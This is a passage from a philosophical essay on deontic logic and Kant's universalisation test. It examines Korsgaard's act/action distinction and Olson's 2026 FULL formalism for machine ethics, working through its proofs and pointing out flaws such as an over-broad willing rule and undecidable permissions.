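Standard deontic logic treats ordinary duties in the same way. If a debtor may pay in cash or by cheque, neither method is obligatory, but paying is. Kahn's argument shows at most that no single maxim is obligatory, and there can be a duty of beneficence even if none is.

The reply does not cover a woman who decides only that she will never help at soup kitchens that serve meat. She has adopted neither a forbidden maxim nor a maxim of helping. She has left open the general question of whether to help, and nothing in Kant's test forbids that. To rule this out, Herman and Korsgaard would need a further duty to settle such questions, which the test of maxims does not provide.

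Kahn's *The Problem with Using a Maxim Permissibility Test* claims that we would have no obligations if Kant's universalisation tests were our only standards. This claim is stronger than what he argues for, since he accepts that it is obligatory not to adopt an impermissible maxim. *Nary an Obligatory Maxim* is more careful and denies only positive duties, which Kahn defines as obligations to adopt a particular maxim. He leaves open whether their absence is a defect in Kant's tests, and suggests that negative duties may be all we need from the tests.

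### Types of act and particular acts

When a duty leaves open how to fulfil it, the agent must choose a particular act. Dunn (2026), in *On Act-Types and Act-Tokens*, assigns this choice to practical judgement, a capacity separate from practical reason. Practical reason, in Dunn's narrow sense, determines the moral status of act types, such as telling a lie. Practical judgement picks out an act token of a given type, or recognises that a proposed token belongs to it. For example, someone may know that lying is wrong and still have to judge whether telling her mother that she likes a sweater would be a lie.

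Dunn bases this on Kant's account of judgement as the ability to bring particular cases under rules. No rule can fully specify its own application, since a rule for applying it would itself need another rule, and so on without end. Kant writes in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (6:390) that "the law can prescribe only the maxim of actions, not actions themselves", and takes this as a sign that the law leaves some latitude. Dunn adds that people usually start from a fairly specific act they want to perform, look for the maxim it falls under, and test that maxim.

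The passage at 6:390 is hard to reconcile with the claim that maxims, strictly speaking, have no deontic properties, at least if the claim is meant to describe Kant's own usage. It does not refute Kahn's argument about obligatory maxims, which concerns what follows from the universalisation tests, regardless of what Kant believed.

Von Wright made a similar division in 1951 when he applied deontic operators to kinds of act rather than to "act-individuals". O'Neill, in a passage Dunn quotes, gives the reason that the act people are deliberating about does not exist yet, so there is no token to evaluate. Dunn disagrees and holds that agents can consider possible tokens. Hintikka's formula O(∃x R(x)) is compatible with either view, because it requires some act of repaying without specifying which.

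A token belongs to many types, which may differ in deontic status. The egoist's repayment is a case of both paying a debt and doing whatever is best for oneself. If a token is forbidden whenever it belongs to a forbidden type, his repayment is forbidden, and Parfit's objection applies. If a token is permissible whenever it belongs to a permissible type, as Hoesch and Sticker's definition suggests, the repayment is permissible, but so is a theft that falls under some contrived permissible type. Judgement, as Dunn describes it, matches tokens with types, but a logic would also need a rule for tokens whose types conflict in status.

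Dunn gives maxims the form "in circumstances of type C, do actions of type A", which the two-place operator O{A|C} can already express. His act types do not include the purpose either, so the swindler and the joker would fall under the same maxim.

### Actions that include their ends

In her later work, including *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard distinguishes an act, such as making a false promise, from an action, which is an act done for the sake of an end. Making a false promise to get money is therefore a different action from making one to calm a child. The same distinction would separate the swindler from the joker. A maxim describes an action in this sense. This fits her view that Kant's formula tests the reasons "embodied in our maxims", since the end is part of the reason.

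If Korsgaard is right, much of the dispute over whether deontic status belongs to actions or to maxims disappears. Let A/G stand for doing A for the sake of G. An operator on A/G applies to an action, as Kahn's remark requires, and that action includes the purpose, as Singh wanted. The swindler and the joker perform the same act but different actions, so F(A/G) can be true of one and not the other. Parfit's egoist is also easier to classify, because his action is paying a debt in order to protect his reputation and does not include his general policy of egoism.

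The notation alone would not be enough to apply Kant's test, because the logic must still be able to separate the action A from the end G. The notation also does not give every action an opposite that the test can evaluate, since someone who does not do A for the sake of G may be doing A for another end, doing something else, or sleeping.

Obligations also need different treatment from prohibitions. F(A/G) leaves people free to do A for other ends, as the joke about the castle requires. O(A/G) would require them to do A for the sake of G. Suppose that charging a fair price for the sake of honesty were obligatory in this sense. Kant's shopkeeper, who charges the fair price for the sake of trade, would then violate his duty, although Kant says that he conforms to it. The shopkeeper's duty therefore has to leave the end open. We can write it as O(∃G (A/G)), which requires him to charge the fair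 price for some end or other, without implying that there is a particular end for which he must charge it.

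## Olson's 2026 logic: operators applied to an act done for a purpose

Korsgaard defines an action as an act done for the sake of an end. This notion has a close counterpart in the logic that the computer scientist Taylor Olson presented in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* in April 2026. Olson works on machine ethics, and his doctoral thesis presented a formalism with which artificial agents learn and reason about norms, according to his University of Iowa staff page, *Taylor Olson, PhD*. He calls his new logic the Formula of the Universal Law Logic, or FULL. Its operators for "permissible", "impermissible" and "obligatory" apply only to an act together with its purpose.

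### The language and the test

FULL has expressions for what agents do, Does(a, act), for what they will, Wills(a, φ), and for causal claims, Causes(φ, ψ). A maxim has the form

For(φ, ψ),

read "doing φ for the purpose ψ". Here φ states that an agent does or omits something, and ψ can be any first-order formula, meaning one whose quantifiers range over things such as agents and jobs. There is no place for circumstances. Olson takes Perm as basic and defines the other two operators from it:

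- Imp(For(φ, ψ)) means ¬Perm(For(φ, ψ)).
- Obl(For(φ, ψ)) means Imp(For(¬φ, ψ)).

Perm(Does(a, act)) is therefore ungrammatical. This restriction meets Singh's demand that the operator take the maxim as its input, but it also means that some ordinary duties cannot be expressed. For example, expressing the shopkeeper's duty to charge a fair price for some end or other would require a quantifier over purposes, which FULL lacks.

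Numbered rules, R1 to R6, govern willing, acting and causing. The proofs depend mainly on these:

- **R2.** Nobody wills both a thing and its opposite: Wills(a, ¬φ) → ¬Wills(a, φ).
- **R3.** If φ → ψ holds in the world under discussion, whoever wills φ also wills ψ.
- **R4′.** Willing anything requires certain facts, such as being alive.
- **R6.** Acting on a maxim requires that the act cause the purpose: For(φ, ψ) → Causes(φ, ψ). The proof about murder cites R5 at the corresponding step.

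Olson universalises a maxim by replacing the names in it with variables. The maxim "Karli makes Jan a false promise in order to have money to travel" becomes "everyone who wills to have money to travel makes somebody a false promise". This universal law, UL(M), is a material implication with the purpose on the left and the act on the right.

Let Γ be a consistent set of sentences that describes the agent's world. The maxim M of an agent a is permissible if and only if no contradiction follows from Γ together with

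Wills(a, UL(M)) ∧ Wills(a, M).

The purpose determines both who has to do the act (in UL(M)) and what the act has to cause (through R6). The swindler and the joker who tell the same story about a castle can therefore get different verdicts. In the swindler's universal law, everyone who wants a loan tells the story, while in the joker's, everyone who wants to amuse a friend tells it, and only the loan depends on the friend's belief. R6 also improves on the definition of effectiveness in *Automated Kantian Ethics* because it requires a causal connection, whereas that definition is a biconditional between willing and the goal.

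### The false promise, line by line

Write k for Karli and j for Jan. Let FP(x, y) mean that x makes y a false promise to repay, and Money(x) that x has money to travel. Karli's maxim and its universal law are

M = For(FP(k, j), Money(k)),

UL(M) = ∀x(Wills(x, Money(x)) → ∃y FP(x, y)).

Olson assumes three facts about Karli's world:

- **B1.** Somebody other than Karli wills to have money to travel.
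- **B2.** A promise to repay gets the promiser this money only if the person promised believes it.
- **B3.** People believe promises to repay only if nobody in their world makes false ones.

The proof then runs as follows.

1. Suppose that Karli wills UL(M) and wills M.
2. By B1, if UL(M) is true, somebody makes a false promise. By R3, Karli wills that somebody makes a false promise.
3. By B3, if somebody makes a false promise, nobody believes promises to repay. By R3, Karli wills that nobody believes them.
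4. By B2, if nobody believes such promises, they do not get anyone money to travel. By R3, Karli wills that they do not.
5. A false promise is a kind of promise, so Karli wills ¬Causes(FP(k, j), Money(k)).
6. By R2, she does not will Causes(FP(k, j), Money(k)).
7. By R6, M implies Causes(FP(k, j), Money(k)). Since she wills M, by R3 she does will Causes(FP(k, j), Money(k)).

Lines 6 and 7 contradict each other, so M is not permissible. The proof follows Korsgaard's practical reading closely.

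However, B3 is too strong, because it makes a single false promise enough to destroy all trust. If Karli acts on her maxim, she makes a false promise, so by B3 and B2 no promise gets anyone money. But by R6 her promise does get her the money. M is therefore impossible in a world where B2 and B3 hold, and willing it leads to a contradiction even without the universal law. This does not fit Kant's example, in which the lie works as long as others keep their promises.

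We could restore the role of the universal law by assuming a weaker fact, that people stop believing promises if many want money to travel and all who want it make false promises. Karli's single lie would then leave trust intact, but UL(M) would destroy it. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional breaches and that the quantifiers "all" and "some" cannot express this. He plans to add quantifiers such as "few" and "most".

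### Murder and never helping

The second example is Korsgaard's job-seeker. Karli's maxim is to murder Jan, the other candidate, in order to be hired over her and hold the job securely. Olson assumes that murdering a rival secures the job only if nobody murders the murderer, and that somebody else wills to be hired over Karli. If everyone with this purpose murdered their rivals, that person would murder Karli. So in willing her maxim as a universal law, Karli wills that murdering Jan not secure her the job, while in willing the maxim itself she wills that it does.

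Olson justifies the second assumption by noting that Karli cannot be certain that nobody else wants her job. But the proof needs an actual rival, and Karli's uncertainty doesn't establish that there is one. Jan presumably wants the job, so this gap is easy to fill. It matters more that Olson simply stipulates that secure possession of the job is part of Karli's purpose. The proof would fail if she wanted only to be hired, and revenge remains as hard to condemn as it was for Korsgaard.

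In the third example, Karli resolves never to help anyone in order to have time for leisure. Everyone wills to have leisure, and everyone who is alive needs someone else's help. If everyone who wanted leisure refused to help, nobody would help Karli and she would not be alive, so in willing the universal law she wills that she is not alive. By R4′, she must be alive to will anything, and with R3 it follows that she wills to be alive. This contradiction comes from a condition of having a will, whereas the contradictions in the other two examples come from the purpose in the maxim.

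### The surgeon and the false universal law

Olson contrasts the murderer with the surgeon to show that purpose matters. He concludes that the surgeon's maxim, to cut Jan in order to save her life, is permissible, because cutting a willing patient would still save the patient's life if it were a universal law. He does not write out the proof, and writing it out reveals a fault in R3.

Suppose Γ implies that some statement φ is false. A material implication with a false left side is true, so φ → χ and φ → ¬χ both hold in the described world for any χ. By R3, anyone who wills φ wills both χ and ¬χ, which R2 excludes. So in FULL, willing anything that Γ implies is false leads to a contradiction.

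The test requires the agent to will UL(M), which is nearly always false because a single person who has the purpose but does not do the act makes it false. On the pattern of the murder example, the surgeon's universal law is that everyone who wills that somebody's life be saved cuts that person. Jan's husband wants her to live, but he is sitting in the waiting room and does not cut her. If Γ includes these facts, UL(M) is false, willing it is contradictory, and the operation is forbidden. If we delete the husband from the description, this contradiction disappears.

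The same argument forbids the joke about the castle if Γ includes someone who wants to amuse his friend and tells her a different story. It also forbids false promising and murder, but for the wrong reason. Jan wants to be hired over Karli and has not murdered her, and this alone rules out Karli's maxim, so the result does not depend on the security of Karli's job.

The problem also affects M itself. If Γ includes the fact that the surgeon does not operate, M is false, so willing M is contradictory and it follows that operating was forbidden. Even without R3, Γ must not include the fact that she does not will UL(M), because the test would immediately contradict it. But people who act on a maxim seldom will it as a universal law, and Kleingeld's reading of Kant does not assume that they do.

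### Restricting the rule

Other modal logics avoid this result by limiting the corresponding rule to theorems. In standard deontic logic, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, O(p) → O(q) follows when p → q is a *theorem*, but not when p → q merely happens to be true. Wen (2020), in *Some Common Mistakes in the Teaching and Textbooks of Modal Logic*, explains the reason with the rule of necessitation, which takes us from φ to "necessarily φ". This rule preserves truth across a whole model, since whatever is true at every world is necessary at every world, but it does not preserve truth at a single world. We cannot infer that it is necessarily raining today from the fact that it is raining today, so the rule cannot apply to premises. The step from φ → ψ to "if necessarily φ, then necessarily ψ" is sound under the same limit.

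With R3 restricted in this way, willing a falsehood is no longer contradictory. We can interpret "Karli wills φ" to mean that φ is true at every world that fits her will. At those worlds, everyone who wants to save Jan may cut her, whatever the husband does in the actual world.

Unfortunately, the restriction also blocks the proof about false promising. B1, B2 and B3 are not theorems of logic, so nothing prevents Karli from willing a world where everyone makes false promises and everyone believes them. The murder proof fails in the same way.

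A compromise is to choose a set of facts, Δ, that the agent must keep in the world of the universal law, and to let R3 use only implications that follow from Δ. For false promising, Δ would contain B1, B2 and the weakened form of B3. It would exclude the fact that Ben wants to travel and is saving for it honestly, because that fact is inconsistent with UL(M). But consistency with UL(M) does not determine Δ, just as consistency did not determine what the borrower must give up in Powers's proposal about belief revision. General causal claims seem better candidates for Δ than reports of what particular people do, but B1 is such a report and the printed proof relies on it.

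The surgeon's maxim can fail even with a sensible Δ. Suppose Δ contains the facts that Jan's husband wants her to live, that he has no medical training, and that an operation will not save a patient whom untrained people are also cutting. Under the universal law the husband cuts Jan too, so the surgeon wills that her own operation not save Jan. But in willing her maxim she also wills that the operation save Jan, so the maxim fails by the same reasoning as the murderer's.

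The cause is the missing place for circumstances. The surgeon's maxim is to operate when she is qualified and the patient needs and wants the operation, and its universal version would not concern the husband. Adding these conditions to the description of the act does not help. The act stands on the right of the arrow in UL(M), so the husband would still have to do something, namely perform a qualified operation. The conditions have to stand on the left, beside the purpose:

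∀x∀y(C(x, y) ∧ Wills(x, Saved(y)) → Does(x, cut(y))).

Adding a place for C lets people use it to tailor maxims, but Olson's system already depends on good descriptions. He notes that the maxim might pass if we described the murder, truly, as destroying a collection of cells, and he grants that choosing the right description probably still takes moral judgement.

### Sorting the contradictions

Olson also defines the two kinds of contradiction formally. Let M be For(φ, ψ). A contradiction in conception occurs when Γ and the two assumptions about willing imply

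Wills(a, Causes(φ, ψ)) ∧ Wills(a, ¬Causes(φ, ψ)).

A contradiction in the will occurs when they imply Wills(a, χ) ∧ Wills(a, ¬χ) for some fact χ that must hold for the agent to will anything, such as that the agent is alive. The first kind of contradiction yields perfect (strict) duties, and this second kind yields imperfect (wide) ones.

As written, these definitions do not distinguish contradictions in conception from contradictions in the will. In classical logic a contradiction implies every statement. If M is forbidden, then Γ and the two assumptions are inconsistent, so they imply both of the formulas above. False promising therefore also counts as a contradiction in the will, and never helping also counts as a contradiction in conception.

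A two-stage version would do better. It would first check whether UL(M) and Causes(φ, ψ) are consistent with the facts in Δ and, if they are, add the facts that any will requires and check again. False promising fails at the first stage. Karli's maxim of never helping reaches the second stage only if Δ leaves out the fact that dead people have no leisure. Olson remarks that refusing help would no longer be an effective means to leisure, since Karli would not be alive to enjoy it. If Δ includes that fact, her maxim fails at the first stage and her duty to help becomes perfect, though Kant classifies it as imperfect.

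### Obliged to help for the sake of leisure

From the third example Olson derives a corollary, which he reads as "karli must help some agent(s)". Since never helping for the sake of leisure is impermissible, the definition of Obl gives

Obl(For(∃x Does(k, help(x)), Leisure(k))).

On Olson's own reading, such formulas make it obligatory to help somebody *for the purpose of having leisure*. If Karli helps a neighbour out of kindness, she has not done what the formula requires. Olson does not draw the stranger corollary of the murder example, that Karli ought to refrain from murdering Jan and to do so for the purpose of being hired over her.

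The definition negates the act and keeps the purpose. The result is the opposite maxim whose existence Kahn denies in *Nary an Obligatory Maxim from Kant’s Universalizability Tests*, but hardly anybody would act on it.

FULL also allows a maxim to be both obligatory and forbidden. Suppose Karli considers whistling in order to get money to travel, and Γ includes the fact that neither whistling nor refraining from it gets anybody money. By R6, acting on either maxim requires that it work. In willing either one, Karli therefore wills that it works, and by R3 she also wills the fact that it does not. Both maxims are therefore forbidden. But whistling for money is by definition obligatory if refraining for money is forbidden, so it is also obligatory. Standard deontic logic has an axiom that rules this out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that, given the usual definitions, this axiom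 is equivalent to the traditional division of everything into the obligatory, the impermissible and the optional. FULL has no such axiom. Choosing Δ carefully would not help, since the test most needs to keep facts about which means work.

The definition of Obl could also require that For(φ, ψ) be permissible. This would remove the conflict, but probably the corollary too. Helping people takes time, so it is not normally a way to get leisure, and a maxim of helping for that purpose would fail as whistling does.

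A more charitable reading treats the purpose as a condition. Olson says that imperfect duties require the agent to act in a certain way "given purpose" ψ, so the corollary might mean that if Karli pursues leisure, she must sometimes help. This is sensible, and everyone in the example has the duty because everyone wills leisure. But it turns Obl into something like the two-place operator O{A|B}, with the purpose as B, while Perm and Imp still apply to acts done *for* a purpose. Anyone who stopped caring about leisure would also lose the duty, whereas Kant's duty to help others does not depend on such a wish.

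### Acts that fail and acts done for their own sake

R6 implies that whoever acts on a maxim achieves its purpose. Suppose a borrower makes a false promise to get money, and the lender refuses him. Under R6, he did not make the promise for the purpose of getting money, because it did not cause him to get any. He therefore did not act on the forbidden maxim, and since FULL does not prohibit the act alone, he did nothing forbidden. But ordinary morality condemns him just as much as a borrower whose lie works.

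Olson's explanation supports a weaker rule. He says that people who act on a maxim *take* their action to be a cause of their purpose, which can be true of someone who is mistaken. We could replace R6 with

Wills(a, For(φ, ψ)) → Wills(a, Causes(φ, ψ)).

This gives line 7 of the proof directly, without implying that anyone's promise succeeds. A borrower whose promise fails then acts on the same maxim as one whose promise succeeds.

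Neither rule suits acts done for their own sake. Mandle quotes Kant's *Metaphysics of Morals* (6:395), "every maxim of action contains an end", and adds that the end may be the deed itself. A merchant who charges a fair price because justice requires it has no further goal. His maxim in FULL would be For(φ, φ), and R6 requires that charging the fair price cause itself. If Γ entails that nothing causes itself, his maxim is forbidden. A merchant who charges the same price to protect his reputation can pass, since fair prices would still earn trust if every merchant charged them. FULL would then forbid acting from duty and permit acting from self-interest. An exception for cases where φ and ψ are the same would avoid this, and would probably be enough.

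### Permission as the absence of a proof

A maxim is permissible under the test when there is no proof of a contradiction. A computer can search for such a proof by working through all possible derivations in order, and it will eventually find one if one exists. If none exists, the search may go on forever, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general procedure can recognise every such case in first-order logic. Since Γ may contain any first-order sentences, a machine given enough time can confirm every prohibition in FULL, but no general method can confirm every permission. In the surgeon's case, the search may therefore never establish that she may operate, however long it runs. The difficulty is smaller in practice, because a description limited to a fixed, finite list of people and things leaves only finitely many cases to check.

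Olson adds a default assumption that a maxim is impermissible if it cannot be proved permissible. This would make a machine cautious if it stopped searching and forbade whatever it had not yet cleared. It does not guard against missing knowledge, because the test proves a maxim permissible by failing to find a contradiction, and a machine with few background facts finds few contradictions. Without B2 and B3, for example, nothing in the proof connects false promises with the loss of trust, so false promising becomes permissible. Olson's claim for the system is therefore conditional on sufficient background knowledge. Adding facts to Γ can turn a permission into a prohibition, but under the ordinary rules of inference in the printed proofs it can never do the reverse.

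The background knowledge Γ must also be free of moral claims. Suppose Γ includes the claim that Karli never wills a permissible maxim. If the test finds no contradiction, her maxim is permissible, so she does not will it, which contradicts the assumption that she does. If that contradiction makes the maxim impermissible, she can will it and the contradiction disappears, so the test gives no stable answer. Olson intends Γ to contain only non-normative facts, and a rule that keeps Perm, Imp and Obl out of both Γ and the search for contradictions would exclude such cases.
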